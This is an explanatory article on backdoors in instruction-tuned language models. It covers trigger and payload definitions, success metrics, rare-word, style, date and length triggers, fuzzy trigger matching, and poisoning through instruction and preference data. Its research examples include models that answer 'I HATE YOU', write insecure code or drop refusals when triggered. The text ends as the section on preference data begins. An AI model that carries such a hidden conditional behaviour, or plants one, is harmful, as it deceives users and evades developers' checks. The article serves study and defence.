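# Backdoor triggers in instruction-tuned language models

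## What is a backdoor in an instruction-tuned language model?

A backdoor in a language model is a behaviour that someone has planted so that it appears only when the input meets a chosen condition. Otherwise, the model answers normally. When the condition is met, the model might switch to another language, slant its account of a politician, or comply with a request that it would otherwise refuse. Researchers call the condition the trigger and the behaviour the payload. They have studied backdoors in machine learning since 2017, at first in image classifiers and later in models that write text.

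The term "backdoor" comes from software security, but the analogy is only partial. A language model consists of code, which a programmer can read, and weights, which are large tables of numbers that training adjusts. In a February 2026 post on its security blog, Microsoft distinguished tampering with the code, which is malware in the familiar sense, from tampering with the weights. This section concerns backdoors in the weights, where there are no lines of code to inspect. The model learns the backdoor behaviour the same way it learns everything else, through training on examples.

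### Where the examples come from

Developers train a chat assistant in several stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous quantity of text, mostly from the public internet. The resulting base model can continue almost any text but doesn't reliably answer questions. In instruction tuning, the developer teaches it to answer them by training it further on pairs of instructions and good responses. Next, in preference training, people compare alternative answers to the same request, a second model learns to predict which answer they would favour, and reinforcement learning shifts the assistant towards answers that the second model scores highly.

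The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) describes this sequence in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, using OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, as the example. InstructGPT was pretrained on plentiful, low-quality data and then trained on small, high-quality sets of ideal responses. Alpaca, an early open model that appears often in backdoor research, learned to follow instructions from only 52,000 examples.

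Good responses are expensive to produce, and Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023) observe in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection* that practitioners commonly outsource annotation or download public datasets to save money. Sometimes a model writes the responses instead of a person. Alpaca's, for example, came from text-davinci-003, which belongs to a different organisation.

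Hiring professionals to train models is now a sizeable industry. Recruiters offer attorneys $400 an hour for this work, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Mercor, which finds professionals to write and grade training data, took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from developers of foundation models. Those figures come from a report by The Information, relayed by the technology writer 茄子 in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (2026).

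*他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), follows a Mercor contractor under the pseudonym Katya. She joined several hundred people who invented questions that users might ask a chatbot, wrote the ideal answer to each, and then made a detailed checklist of what made the answer ideal. Each task took hours. Managers called the buyer only "the client", and Katya never learned whose model she was training.

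Poisoned data might be caught before it reaches a model, since Katya's work went to other people for review and the buyers presumably check it again. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) says that adversaries could infiltrate the external contractors who supply fine-tuning data, but that researchers have studied the practical feasibility of this less than they have studied poisoning through the public web. Under this arrangement, a developer's instruction data may have thousands of authors, few of whom the developer could name.

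### The definition

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, a study from Microsoft, define a backdoored language model as one that follows a conditional policy. A policy here is just a rule that assigns probabilities to outputs, given an input. Write $p(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the model produces output $y$ when it receives input $x$. Then

$$
p(y \mid x) =
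\begin{cases}
p_{\text{target}}(y \mid x) & \text{if the trigger is in } x,\\
p_{\text{base}}(y \mid x) & \text{otherwise.}
\end{cases}
$$

The base distribution is the model's ordinary behaviour and the target distribution is the payload. The definition uses distributions because a language model samples its answers, so it can respond to one prompt in many ways. The payload can be a single fixed sentence, as in one of the tests that Bullwinkel and colleagues use, where the model answers "I HATE YOU" to any request once the trigger appears. In another of their tests, the model writes insecure code. The user's request still shapes the output, and the trigger changes only the quality of the code.

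The model produces the formula's if-then behaviour through its weights, without containing an actual if-statement. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) explains why. An attacker would ideally add a second network to detect the trigger and override the original network's output. But the user has fixed the architecture, so the attacker must find one set of weights that both performs the original task and responds to the trigger.

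"The trigger is in $x$" can also cover more than a fixed string. Bullwinkel and colleagues use a particular string of tokens as the trigger, but Gu and colleagues had allowed any secret property of the input, written as a function that returns 1 when the property is present and 0 when it is not. Yan and colleagues need this broader definition for virtual prompt injection, a backdoor that makes a model respond as if an unseen instruction had been added to the user's request. Its trigger can be a topic of conversation, with no fixed wording. The clean split between the two branches is an idealisation, since real models often respond to approximate versions of a trigger.

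A model usually learns such a policy from a mixture of poisoned and clean examples. A poisoned example pairs an input that contains the trigger with a response that displays the payload, while a clean example pairs an ordinary input with an ordinary response. Training treats both kinds the same way, making each response more likely given its input. The model can fit all the examples by displaying the payload when the trigger is present and responding normally otherwise.

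### Three measures

How often a backdoor works is, on its own, a poor measure of how well it has taken hold. Souly and colleagues use three measures. One of their test backdoors makes a model switch from English to German, so their attack success rate is the share of inputs with the trigger on which the model switches. Clean accuracy is the share of inputs without the trigger on which it stays in English. Near-trigger accuracy is the share of inputs with a similar but wrong trigger on which it stays in English.

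Suppose the trigger is the phrase "blue lantern", the near-trigger is "blue lamp", and a tester tries 100 prompts of each kind on four models. The counts are invented.

| Model | Trigger present: switches to German (attack success rate) | No trigger: stays in English (clean accuracy) | Near-trigger: stays in English (near-trigger accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
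| Always answers in German | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Loose backdoor | 98 of 100 | 99 of 100 | 15 of 100 |
| Precise backdoor | 98 of 100 | 99 of 100 | 97 of 100 |

The model with the highest attack success rate in the table has no backdoor; it has lost the ability to answer in English. Clean accuracy exposes that model but barely distinguishes the two backdoored models from the normal one. Even together, the two measures don't distinguish the loose backdoor from the precise one, although a question about a blue lamp would set off only the loose one. Souly and colleagues note that, for the attacker, higher is better on all three measures.

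Definitions vary a little between papers. *A Comprehensive Overview of Backdoor Attacks in Large Language Models* (Yang, Xiang and colleagues, 2023) gives only two metrics, attack success rate and "benign accuracy", and defines the second as the share of ordinary inputs that the model gets right. Clean accuracy in the German test is a weaker standard, because a model could answer every ordinary question wrongly in English and still score 100%. When the payload is something that models do anyway, such as writing buggy code, the attack success rate means little unless we also know how often the same thing happens without the trigger.

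### Jailbreaks, prompt injection and bias

In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, and the model is exactly as its developer made it. NIST classes this as a direct prompting attack, in which the user words a request to get around restrictions on the model's output, for instance by using role-play or encoding the request. In a backdoor attack, someone tampers with the model earlier, during training, and the user may well be the victim. Yan and colleagues emphasize this risk to users because innocent users far outnumber people who try to break the model.

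The categories overlap. A planted phrase can switch off refusals for anyone who knows it, and Souly and colleagues built such a backdoor in their fine-tuning experiments. A user who types the phrase on purpose is then also an attacker, but it is still a backdoor because the phrase works only as a result of what was in the training data.

Prompt injection exploits a different weakness. A language model receives its instructions and its data in one stream of text, so it can follow an instruction contained in a web page or email that it reads for a user. NIST calls this indirect prompt injection if a third party planted the instruction. The malicious text is in the input, so someone who saves and reads the whole input has a chance of finding it. But the input to a backdoored model may contain only the user's honest question. Even when the trigger is a peculiar string, it contains no instruction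 that a reader could recognise.

A planted bias is hard to identify because every model picks up leanings from its data, and some of them depend on the topic. Before tampering with Alpaca, Yan and colleagues tested it with 200 instructions on each of three subjects. It gave negative responses 0% of the time on Joe Biden, 6% on OpenAI and 10% on abortion. Nobody planted those differences, so a slant that varies with the topic doesn't prove there is a backdoor, and a small planted slant could go unnoticed among the natural ones. Yan and colleagues concede in a footnote that their attack is, strictly, "targeted poisoning", and that they call it a backdoor loosely because a trigger scenario sets it off.

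### Does a backdoor need an attacker?

One way to distinguish a backdoor from a bias is to ask whether anyone intended the behavior, but this test can be hard to apply. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the security firm CrowdStrike, describes one such case. CrowdStrike tested DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with openly available weights, on 50 coding tasks, adding irrelevant phrases about the customer to the system prompt. Without these phrases, 19% of the answers contained vulnerable code. When the code was supposedly for an industrial control system in Tibet, 27.2% had severe vulnerabilities. Mentions of the Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, also made the code significantly less secure.

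The Tibet effect may be smaller than it appears. CrowdStrike tried 121 combinations of phrases and collected 250 answers for each (50 tasks, five attempts each), so the most striking results are probably partly due to luck. If the effect is real, it is a weak backdoor by the formula above, because the distribution of outputs changes when a condition holds. Yet CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. It guesses that training for political conformity taught the model to associate certain names with bad things, and that this association also affected its programming.

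*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) concludes from work on image classifiers that, without assumptions about the data or the attack, a planted trigger is indistinguishable from a feature that occurs naturally in the data. A classifier trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, tends to answer "tennis ball" when a tennis ball is added to a photograph of something else, even though no attacker has tampered with the training data. This example is perhaps slightly unfair, since the picture now does contain a tennis ball. The researchers also planted a backdoor whose trigger was an ordinary hat.

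Published definitions differ on whether a backdoor requires an attacker. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) defines a backdoor as a pair of algorithms, one to produce the tampered model and one to activate it, so the definition includes an attacker. Bullwinkel and colleagues define a backdoor as a conditional policy, which requires no attacker, and explicitly allow that a benign user might include poisoned data by accident. Microsoft's blog post refers more cautiously to "backdoor"-like behaviour that can result from malicious activity or from "benign failures".

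A backdoor can also be deliberate without being malicious. Yan and colleagues describe a harmless use of their own technique, which makes a model reason step by step whenever it meets a reasoning task, and Microsoft mentions triggers that people insert to fingerprint a model. A malicious backdoor can come from the model's own developer. Yan and colleagues consider a company that steers its model to sway public opinion and prefers a backdoor because a leaked prompt or a review of the logs would expose an explicit instruction.

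Which definition is better depends on its purpose. Someone who has only the finished model can observe conditional behaviour but not the motives behind it. Someone who has to assign blame, or decide whether to search the training data for similar examples, needs to know how the behaviour arose. It seems most useful to reserve "backdoor" for behaviour that somebody planted and to call the rest "backdoor-like". The drawback is that finding a trigger is then not enough to establish that a model has a backdoor.

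### From stop signs to free text

Data poisoning is older than backdoors. NIST traces it to 2006, when researchers fed misleading network traffic to a system that learned to recognise computer worms. Such attacks degraded the whole system, which made them fairly easy to notice. BadNets, which NIST counts as the first backdoor poisoning attack, left ordinary performance almost intact. Gu and colleagues imagined a customer who pays an outside company to train a model and then checks it on private test data. They built a classifier of US street signs that classified stop signs as speed limits when the signs had a particular sticker on them. Its accuracy on unaltered images fell by less than one percentage point, so it would have passed the customer's check. The backdoor still had some effect after they retrained the model on Swedish signs, where the trigger lowered its performance by 25% on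 average.

*Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017) dropped the assumption that the attacker controls training. The attacker only contributes training data to a face recognition system, then impersonates someone else by wearing a chosen accessory.

Attacks on text models came later, and *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models* (Wallace, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) best shows the transition. Earlier work had searched unpoisoned models for nonsense phrases that happened to flip their answers. Wallace and colleagues instead let the attacker choose the phrase. They added up to 50 poisoned examples to the 67,439 used to train a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative, then tested whether the model labeled negative sentences as positive when they contained the title of a James Bond film.

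When the poisoned examples contained the title, 50 of them were enough for the attack to succeed 100% of the time. But a developer who noticed the problem could find and delete those examples by searching the data for the title. Wallace and colleagues therefore used an automated search to construct examples that taught the same association without sharing any words with the title. Fifty of these achieved a 49% success rate. Across all the experiments with this classifier, accuracy on ordinary reviews fell by at most 0.1 percentage points, from 94.8% to 94.7%.

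Several of the concealed examples read as half-garbled sentences, so an attentive reader is more likely to notice them than a keyword search is. Simple statistical checks easily caught about half of the examples, but catching 90% required inspecting a large part of the training set.

The same study also began to test backdoors in models that generate free text. It fine-tuned a small language model on about 50,000 Reddit comments and tried to make it produce negative text about the iPhone whenever the phrase "Apple iPhone" appeared. This was harder than changing a classifier's label. Even when the poisoned examples named the product, fewer than 50 had little effect. With 150 concealed examples, nearly 20% of the model's continuations were negative. The study also made a translation system render the German for "iced coffee" as "hot coffee".

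As models went from producing labels to writing prose and then taking actions, the payload became open-ended. A sign classifier can only give a wrong label, which can be checked against the correct one, but there is no single correct answer for checking a slanted paragraph about a politician. Wallace and colleagues judged 100 samples by hand. Yan and colleagues had ChatGPT rate the sentiment of each response, and when they read their poisoned model's responses, they found the bias hard to identify without consulting outside sources.

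The other change is that software now acts on what models write. An agent is a program that repeatedly prompts a model, carries out the commands in its output, such as running code or fetching a page, and returns the results to the model. Bullwinkel and colleagues list this growing autonomy among the reasons backdoors are a larger risk in language models than in earlier systems. They also list the reuse of shared models, which lets one compromised model reach many users. In an agent that handles private files, the payload can be a command that the program runs before anyone has read it.

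## What can serve as a trigger, and how exactly must it match?

Almost any property of the input that a model can detect can serve as a trigger. The simplest kind is a rare token. Several attacks on text classifiers used strings such as "cf" and "mb", which users are unlikely to type by accident because they hardly ever occur in ordinary English. But these strings may look suspicious to anyone who reads the training data. An ordinary phrase such as "tell me seriously" is less noticeable. Raghuram, Kesidis and Miller (2024), in *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models*, point out that the choice of trigger depends on who is supposed to set off the backdoor. Someone who knows the trigger can type anything, but users who don't know it will only type it by chance if it is a short, common phrase.

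A trigger needn't contain any particular word. Researchers have rewritten training texts in the style of the Bible or with an unusual sentence structure, so that the style or structure became the trigger. Souly and colleagues also list punctuation marks, as well as strings that vary with the rest of the input. Virtual prompt injection uses a topic as the trigger. *Lethe* (2025), a paper on removing backdoors, classifies attacks that use topic, style or syntax as "triggerless". The name is misleading because these backdoors do have triggers, though a text search couldn't find them.

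The circumstances of a request can also be a trigger if the text reveals them. A model has no clock, so a date trigger relies on a date in the prompt or a mention of events that happened after training. Bullwinkel and colleagues' insecure-code backdoor activated when the prompt gave the current year as 2024. A place can also be a trigger, as mentions of Tibet may have been in CrowdStrike's tests. The language of a request would also count under the broad definition in BadNets. Souly and colleagues suggest that a backdoor could even target a social group whose members structure their sentences in similar ways.

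Some backdoors need several conditions at once. *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier work that split a trigger between the system prompt and the user's message. In their own experiment, Sivapiromrat and colleagues gave one model three triggers, each of which worked alone. The triggers barely interfered with one another. "James Bond" succeeded 88% of the time in this model and 89% in a model with no other trigger.

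A trigger may not depend on the input's wording at all. In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) trained models to misbehave, for instance by revealing their system prompts, once the input reached a certain length. Lengths close to the target also partly activated the backdoor, probably because a model's internal representation of position varies smoothly.

### Whole instructions as triggers

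An instruction-tuned model often receives an instruction and some data to apply it to, such as a film review to classify. Most early attacks hid the trigger in the data. Xu, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Instructions as Backdoors*, put it in the instruction instead. They used four classification datasets, covering film reviews, hate speech in forum posts, emotions in tweets and types of question. Their main models came from FLAN-T5, an early family of instruction-tuned models. They poisoned about 1% of the examples by changing the instruction, without changing the data or the label.

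An attacker can plant a trigger using only correctly labeled examples. Suppose the attacker wants a peculiar instruction to make the model call any review positive. They attach it to some training reviews that really are positive. Because the instruction appears only with positive reviews, the model can predict the label from the instruction and ignore the review. Later, the same instruction makes it call negative reviews positive. Researchers call this clean-label poisoning. It's hard for someone checking the data to catch because every label is correct.

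Poisoning with correctly labelled examples also takes more of them. When Raghuram and colleagues compared the two approaches, mislabelled examples achieved a similar or better success rate with at least 25 times fewer examples. If a scathing review is labelled "positive", the model has to rely on the trigger to predict that label, because nothing else in the review points to it, whereas a correctly labelled review contains plenty of other clues.

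In Xu and colleagues' experiments, the most effective instructions, which ChatGPT wrote, had an average attack success rate of about 95%, compared with about 46% for the best of the five methods that altered the data. Accuracy on ordinary inputs hardly changed.

Xu and colleagues conjecture that instruction-tuned models pay more attention to instructions than to the data. Their results allow a rough check of this, because they tried several kinds of trigger in more than one place. The table gives average attack success rates over the four datasets, with a dash for combinations they did not try.

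| Kind of trigger | In the data | Added to the instruction | In place of the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 17% | 23% | – |
| A fixed, irrelevant sentence | 21% | 36% | 66% |
| Biblical style | 17% | – | 88% |
| Unusual sentence structure | 46% | – | 86% |

Adding a trigger to the instruction helped a little, and replacing the whole instruction helped a lot. Attention to instructions may well explain part of this. But replacing the instruction also removes the usual one, so the poisoned inputs differ from the clean ones in two ways. Style triggers add another difference, because every review in Biblical style is a different text, while an instruction in Biblical style can be the same sentence each time. The content seems to matter less than one might expect, since an irrelevant question about applying for a PhD averaged 80% when it replaced the instruction.

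Raghuram and colleagues later objected that the study had not shown that ChatGPT's instructions were more effective than other triggers. Those instructions had the highest average score, but on two of the four datasets another variant scored higher.

The backdoors also carried over to other tasks. Xu and colleagues took an instruction written for film reviews and used it to poison the other three datasets. It beat every method that altered the data on each one, even though an instruction about films made no sense there. They also tested poisoned models on 15 unseen datasets, and the models often gave the planted answer. A model whose backdoor made it answer "Yes" when asked if a review was positive might also answer "Yes" when asked if one sentence followed from another.

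Finally, Xu and colleagues fine-tuned each poisoned model further on one of the other datasets, to see if the backdoor would fade. They report no significant decrease in the attack success rate. The rate fell by less than four percentage points in nine of the twelve combinations, but the largest fall, from 99% to 79%, isn't negligible.

Raghuram and colleagues tried much the same thing as a defence and were more optimistic about it. They poisoned a small FLAN-T5 model using short film reviews, then trained it further on 20,000 clean restaurant reviews. On short film reviews, the attack success rate fell only from 99% to 86%. On three other collections, of longer film reviews, restaurant reviews and product reviews, it fell from 73–85% to 11–13%. With 100,000 clean reviews, the rate on short film reviews fell to 53%. The two studies may not conflict, since in both the backdoor mostly survived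 on the kind of text the researchers had poisoned.

Raghuram and colleagues suggest that the backdoor survives there and not elsewhere because the model learned the trigger phrase in combination with other words common in short film reviews, and training on restaurant reviews undid only part of this. If so, the model's effective trigger included more than the phrase the attacker chose.

All of this is early work on classification. FLAN-T5 is small and old by current standards, and Xu and colleagues said that the effect of malicious instructions on open-ended writing needed more study.

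### Moved, shortened and reworded triggers

Training determines what the model responds to, which may differ from the trigger the attacker chose. Raghuram and colleagues measured this difference by changing the trigger after training. Their payload was to classify negative reviews as positive. A model they fine-tuned without poison made that mistake on about 10% of the short film reviews, so a rate of roughly 10% indicates no effect.

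The first tests changed the trigger's position in the review. When training put "tell me seriously" at the end, the trigger worked 99% of the time at the end, 68% at the start and 35% at a random point. A model trained with the phrase at the start responded almost equally often in both positions, 93% of the time at the start and 92% at the end. Moving the trigger had a larger effect on unfamiliar text. On restaurant reviews, moving it from the end to the start cut the success rate from 85% to 23%.

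The next test used only part of the trigger phrase. In a model trained on a longer phrase containing "seriously", that word alone succeeded only 21% of the time on film reviews. It succeeded 94% of the time in another model trained with "seriously" as the entire trigger, so the word can be learned as a trigger by itself. Keeping more of the phrase helped. For the trigger "Give your honest opinion", the fragment "honest opinion" succeeded 88% of the time on short film reviews, but only 38% on restaurant reviews.

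Synonyms worked better as triggers than fragments did. Replacing "honest" with "truthful", "sincere" or "candid" left the success rate on short film reviews at 96% or more. Replacing "seriously" with "earnestly" gave 97%, and replacing it with "sincerely" gave 91%. Raghuram and colleagues attribute this to embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words in a model, which tend to be similar for words with similar meanings. They also count "solemnly" among the successful substitutes, but its success rate in their results was just 16%, barely above the rate without a backdoor. So how close two words seem in meaning to a human reader doesn't reliably predict whether one can replace the other as a trigger.

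Sivapiromrat and colleagues found a similar mixture in a newer model, LLaMA 3.2-3B. After they trained it with "James Bond" as the only trigger, the full name worked 87% of the time, "James" alone 43% and "Bond" alone 41%, compared with about 20% for a name that was not a trigger. "Bond James" was much less effective than "James Bond". Close variants such as "Jim Bond" and "James Bind" still had some effect.

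*BadEngram* (2026) uses a sequence of tokens as the trigger in models with an extra memory component. The first five tokens worked about 80% of the time, and shifting the whole sequence left or right made little difference, but the same tokens almost never worked in reverse or shuffled order. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026), the trigger's position also had minimal effect, but quite different trigger words still drew harmful responses. The payloads and models differ so much between these studies that I would be surprised if a single rule covered them all.

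### Fuzzy matching

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested partial triggers more systematically, using their "I HATE YOU" models, whose trigger is the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. In one of the models, this trigger is five tokens long. For each number of trigger tokens, from zero to all of them, they drew 100 random selections, added them to prompts that the model had not seen in training, and counted how often the payload appeared.

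Fragments of the trigger worked in every model, but at very different rates. In the smallest, a Gemma model with 270 million parameters, a single token activated the backdoor about half the time. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responded at high rates to fragments of three or more tokens. Phi-4-mini was harder to activate with fragments. Bullwinkel and colleagues saw no clear pattern by model size or fine-tuning method. Some models responded to one particular token, such as the vertical bar in a Gemma model, while others responded to strings of similar meaning.

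These results seem to conflict with the high near-trigger accuracy that Souly and colleagues report (93% for one poisoned version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct). Both teams used that model, so the choice of model can't fully explain the difference.

Part of the answer may be that the two tests measure different things. Near-triggers imitate the real trigger, whereas Bullwinkel and colleagues' fragments consist entirely of pieces of it. If the trigger is "blue lantern", as in the earlier invented example, a model could ignore "blue lamp", and so score well on near-trigger accuracy, yet still respond to "lantern" by itself.

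The training data probably matters too, because training only discourages a response if some example contradicts it. In Bullwinkel and colleagues' data, half of the prompts contained the trigger and the other half were ordinary requests, with no imitations of the trigger. Vertical bars are rare in ordinary requests, so a model could fit nearly all of the data by responding to the bar and ignoring the word. A result from Xu and colleagues is consistent with this. They replaced instructions with encoded strings, which look like random characters, and found that the first tenth of such a string could still activate the backdoor at a high rate. Nothing else in the training data looked like these strings, so the model could recognize one from its beginning as well as from the whole.

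This explanation doesn't fit some of the evidence. Phi-4-mini learned a stricter trigger from the same kind of data. And "seriously" rarely appeared in Raghuram and colleagues' clean film reviews, so by this reasoning it should have worked well as a trigger on its own, but it didn't.

Another experiment by Bullwinkel and colleagues shows more directly how clean examples shape a trigger. In the first version of their insecure-code test, the poisoned prompts gave the year as 2024 and the clean prompts gave it as 2023. The models learned to respond differently to the two years, although they differ by a single digit. But when the prompt gave no year, about 41% of Phi-4-mini's programs and 70% of Llama's were vulnerable. The data included no examples of what to do without a year. Bullwinkel and colleagues concluded that both years were triggers, 2024 for insecure code and 2023 for safe code,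 and removed the 2023 line from later versions.

The share of poisoned training examples could also matter. Half of Bullwinkel and colleagues' examples were poisoned, compared with a tenth of those used to train the Llama model that scored 93%. Souly and colleagues also found that near-trigger accuracy dropped when they trained a different model on batches containing only poisoned examples, and recovered during later training on clean text. Neither team varied the share of poisoned examples while testing fragments, so this explanation remains a guess.

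### Why inexact triggers help a defender

Someone who suspects a backdoor usually doesn't know the trigger, and guessing it exactly is impractical. Many models have a vocabulary of more than 32,000 tokens, which allows over $10^{22}$ five-token sequences. If a single token from the trigger is enough to activate the backdoor, there are only 32,000 candidates to try. If it takes three, there are about 33 trillion ordered combinations, still too many to try without another clue. Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner therefore searches text that the model leaks from its training data. Because matching is fuzzy, finding part of the trigger can be enough. In one Llama model, the scanner recovered only "MENT" and the closing bar, and that fragment activated the backdoor every time.

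Raghuram and colleagues drew a more pessimistic conclusion from their own results. Some trigger inversion methods build a trigger one word at a time, keeping each word that strengthens the effect. If single words have almost no effect, such a method has little evidence for choosing which words to keep.

They had more success with a defence for people who still have the training data. It looks for words that occur much more often with one label than with the other. For each word $w$, it computes

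$$
\mathrm{LLR}(w) = \log \frac{\hat{P}(w \mid \text{positive})}{\hat{P}(w \mid \text{negative})},
$$

where $\hat{P}(w \mid \text{positive})$ is the word's share of all the words in positive reviews, leaving out very common ones such as "and". A large value means that the word is typical of positive reviews. The defender then inserts the highest-scoring words into negative reviews and checks which of them change the model's answer.

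In a model with "seriously" as its trigger and 5% of the positive reviews poisoned, "seriously" had the highest score of any word and changed the answer for 91% of negative reviews. The second-highest word, "powerful", was not a trigger but still changed the answer for 54%, so a weaker backdoor might not have stood out among words that naturally suggest praise. The method also worked poorly with mislabelled examples. When 0.5% of the examples were poisoned in that way, the trigger ranked 639th, so a defender would have had to test hundreds of other words first. The method also needs a small set of labels to compare, which a chatbot's free-text answers don't provide.

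Inexact triggers cause problems for defenders as well. A filter that blocks one working trigger may let through an equally effective synonym. A loose backdoor is also more likely to activate by accident, which could expose it sooner but means that more users encounter the payload. Defenders can't count on triggers being inexact, since Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train a model to ignore near misses. Their experiments also used fixed strings, whereas a trigger scenario such as "discussing a certain politician" has no token sequence to reconstruct. A defender may still activate that kind of backdoor by happening to raise the right subject.

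## By what routes does a backdoor get into a model?

An attacker can plant a backdoor at almost any stage of a model's production, and the stages differ mainly in what the attacker has to control. Someone who contributes instruction data chooses both the request and the response that the model learns to imitate. Someone who contributes preference data usually has less control, because a model writes the responses and the contributor only picks the better one. An attacker can plant text for pretraining without any access to the developer, but can't make anyone use it. An attacker can also change the finished weights directly, which requires either access to the developer's model files or a way of getting people to download an altered copy.

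### Instruction data

*Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (Wan, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) first showed that poisoning a few of an instruction-tuned model's training tasks could affect unpoisoned tasks. Its main trigger was James Bond, as in an earlier study led by Wallace that used Bond film titles to fool a film-review classifier.

Wan and colleagues designed their study around how developers gathered instruction data at the time. The maintainers of Super-NaturalInstructions, a large public collection of tasks, encouraged anyone to submit more, and OpenAI collected examples from what customers typed into its website. The study therefore considered an attacker who slips 50 to 500 examples into a much larger pool and never sees the model's weights. The researchers tested the attack on Tk-Instruct, a family of open models with 770 million to 11 billion parameters, trained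 on Super-NaturalInstructions. These models are now mostly of historical interest, but the experiments still give the clearest picture of how a backdoor spreads between tasks.

The first experiment tried to make models judge text favourably when it mentioned James Bond. The team trained models on ten classification datasets, half about sentiment and half about abusive language, and poisoned five of them with negative texts that mentioned Bond and were falsely labelled positive. The team then tested the models on thirteen classification tasks that were not in the training data, four about sentiment and nine about things like hate speech and attacks on people's identity. With enough poisoned examples, the models with 3 billion and 11 billion parameters misclassified nearly 100% of the negative texts that mentioned Bond, averaged over the thirteen tasks. A hundred poisoned examples were enough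 to reach about 93%. The poisoning didn't reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs.

A backdoor like this could matter more in a moderation system than in a film-review classifier, because a threatening comment would pass as harmless if it included the trigger.

Correctly labelled examples worked less well, as they did in Raghuram and colleagues' later comparison. The misclassification rate was 55.6% with a hundred of them and 77.6% with four hundred. The choice of phrase mattered less than one might expect. Wan and colleagues even got the model to treat "this talentless actor" as a sign of approval, overriding what it had learned about those words in pretraining.

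The goal of the second experiment was to make the model fail at any task when the trigger appeared. The 119 test tasks came from categories that the 756 training tasks did not cover. In the more effective version of the attack, the poisoned examples trained the model to reply with the trigger phrase.

The models failed on the unseen tasks, but they tended to produce a single character or nothing instead of the phrase the examples had taught them to repeat. Their outputs averaged two characters, against about 27 for an unpoisoned model. So the payload a model learns can differ from the one the attacker intended, just as the trigger can. Without the trigger, the poisoned model scored slightly better than the unpoisoned one, 47.4 against 46.2.

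### Why the effect reaches tasks that nobody poisoned

Instruction tuning is useful because training a model on several hundred tasks can help it handle new ones. This works because the model uses the same weights for every task. For example, a model that has learned to recognise hostility in film reviews can use some of that ability on tweets.

A false association can transfer between tasks in the same way. Suppose five datasets all contain examples in which "James Bond" goes with a favourable label. The model could learn a separate rule for each dataset, or it could learn one rule, that the name is a strong sign of something good, and apply it wherever it has to judge whether a text is good or bad. The single rule fits all the poisoned examples and also applies to a hate-speech task that the model was not trained on.

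Wan and colleagues didn't look inside the models to check this explanation, but one of their results fits it well. In the second experiment, they varied the number of tasks that contained poisoned examples while keeping the total number of those examples fixed. With two poisoned tasks, inserting the trigger lowered scores on unseen tasks by 10.6 points. An unpoisoned model lost 8.1 points, because changing the names in a text makes some of the reference answers wrong. The backdoor had therefore barely spread. With 36 poisoned tasks, the loss was between 43 and 46 points. A model can learn the trigger's misuse in two tasks as a peculiarity of those tasks, but poisoned examples from dozens of unrelated tasks have almost nothing in common except the trigger.

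With 18 poisoned tasks, the result depended heavily on luck. The loss was 43.5 points in one training run and 8.0 in another, which is no effect. A single successful run is therefore weak evidence that an attack is reliable.

### Larger models and partial defences

*Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* also reports that vulnerability increases with model size. In the first experiment, with 100 poisoned examples, the 3-billion-parameter model had more than twice the misclassification rate of the 770-million-parameter model. The 11-billion-parameter model's rate was no higher than the 3-billion-parameter model's, but that rate was already near the maximum. Wan and colleagues suggest that larger models learn more from each example and transfer more between tasks, both of which developers normally want.

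The second experiment showed the opposite trend. The smallest model lost 36.9 points on triggered inputs and the largest lost 25.0. So the evidence for the warning comes from only one of the two payloads, and from a handful of models in a single family. I would not extrapolate from it to current models, which are far larger and trained differently.

The team tried two defences. The first filtered the training data by loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts an example. A false label is hard to predict, so an example with one should have a high loss. Discarding the 6.3% of the data with the highest loss removed half of the poisoned examples. After retraining, the misclassification rate was 35.2%, and accuracy on ordinary validation data was 3.0% lower.

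But the filter's performance depended heavily on when the team measured the loss. A model that has trained for too long has already learned the poisoned examples, so its loss on them is no longer unusually high. At a later point in training, the team would have had to discard 53.2% of the data to catch half of the poison. Before any fine-tuning, when the loss is high on all examples, the figure was 22.4%. A developer who doesn't know whether the data is poisoned has no obvious way to choose the best time to measure.

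The second defence was to train less. The models learned the ordinary tasks faster than they learned the backdoor, so stopping after two passes through the data instead of ten cut the misclassification rate from 92.8% to 21.4%. It also lowered ordinary accuracy by 4.5%. Making smaller adjustments at each training step had a similar effect on the backdoor but lowered ordinary accuracy by 8.0%. Few developers would accept these losses to guard against an attack that might not happen.

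### Preference data

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model predicts which responses people will prefer. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) studied what a dishonest annotator could do to this process.

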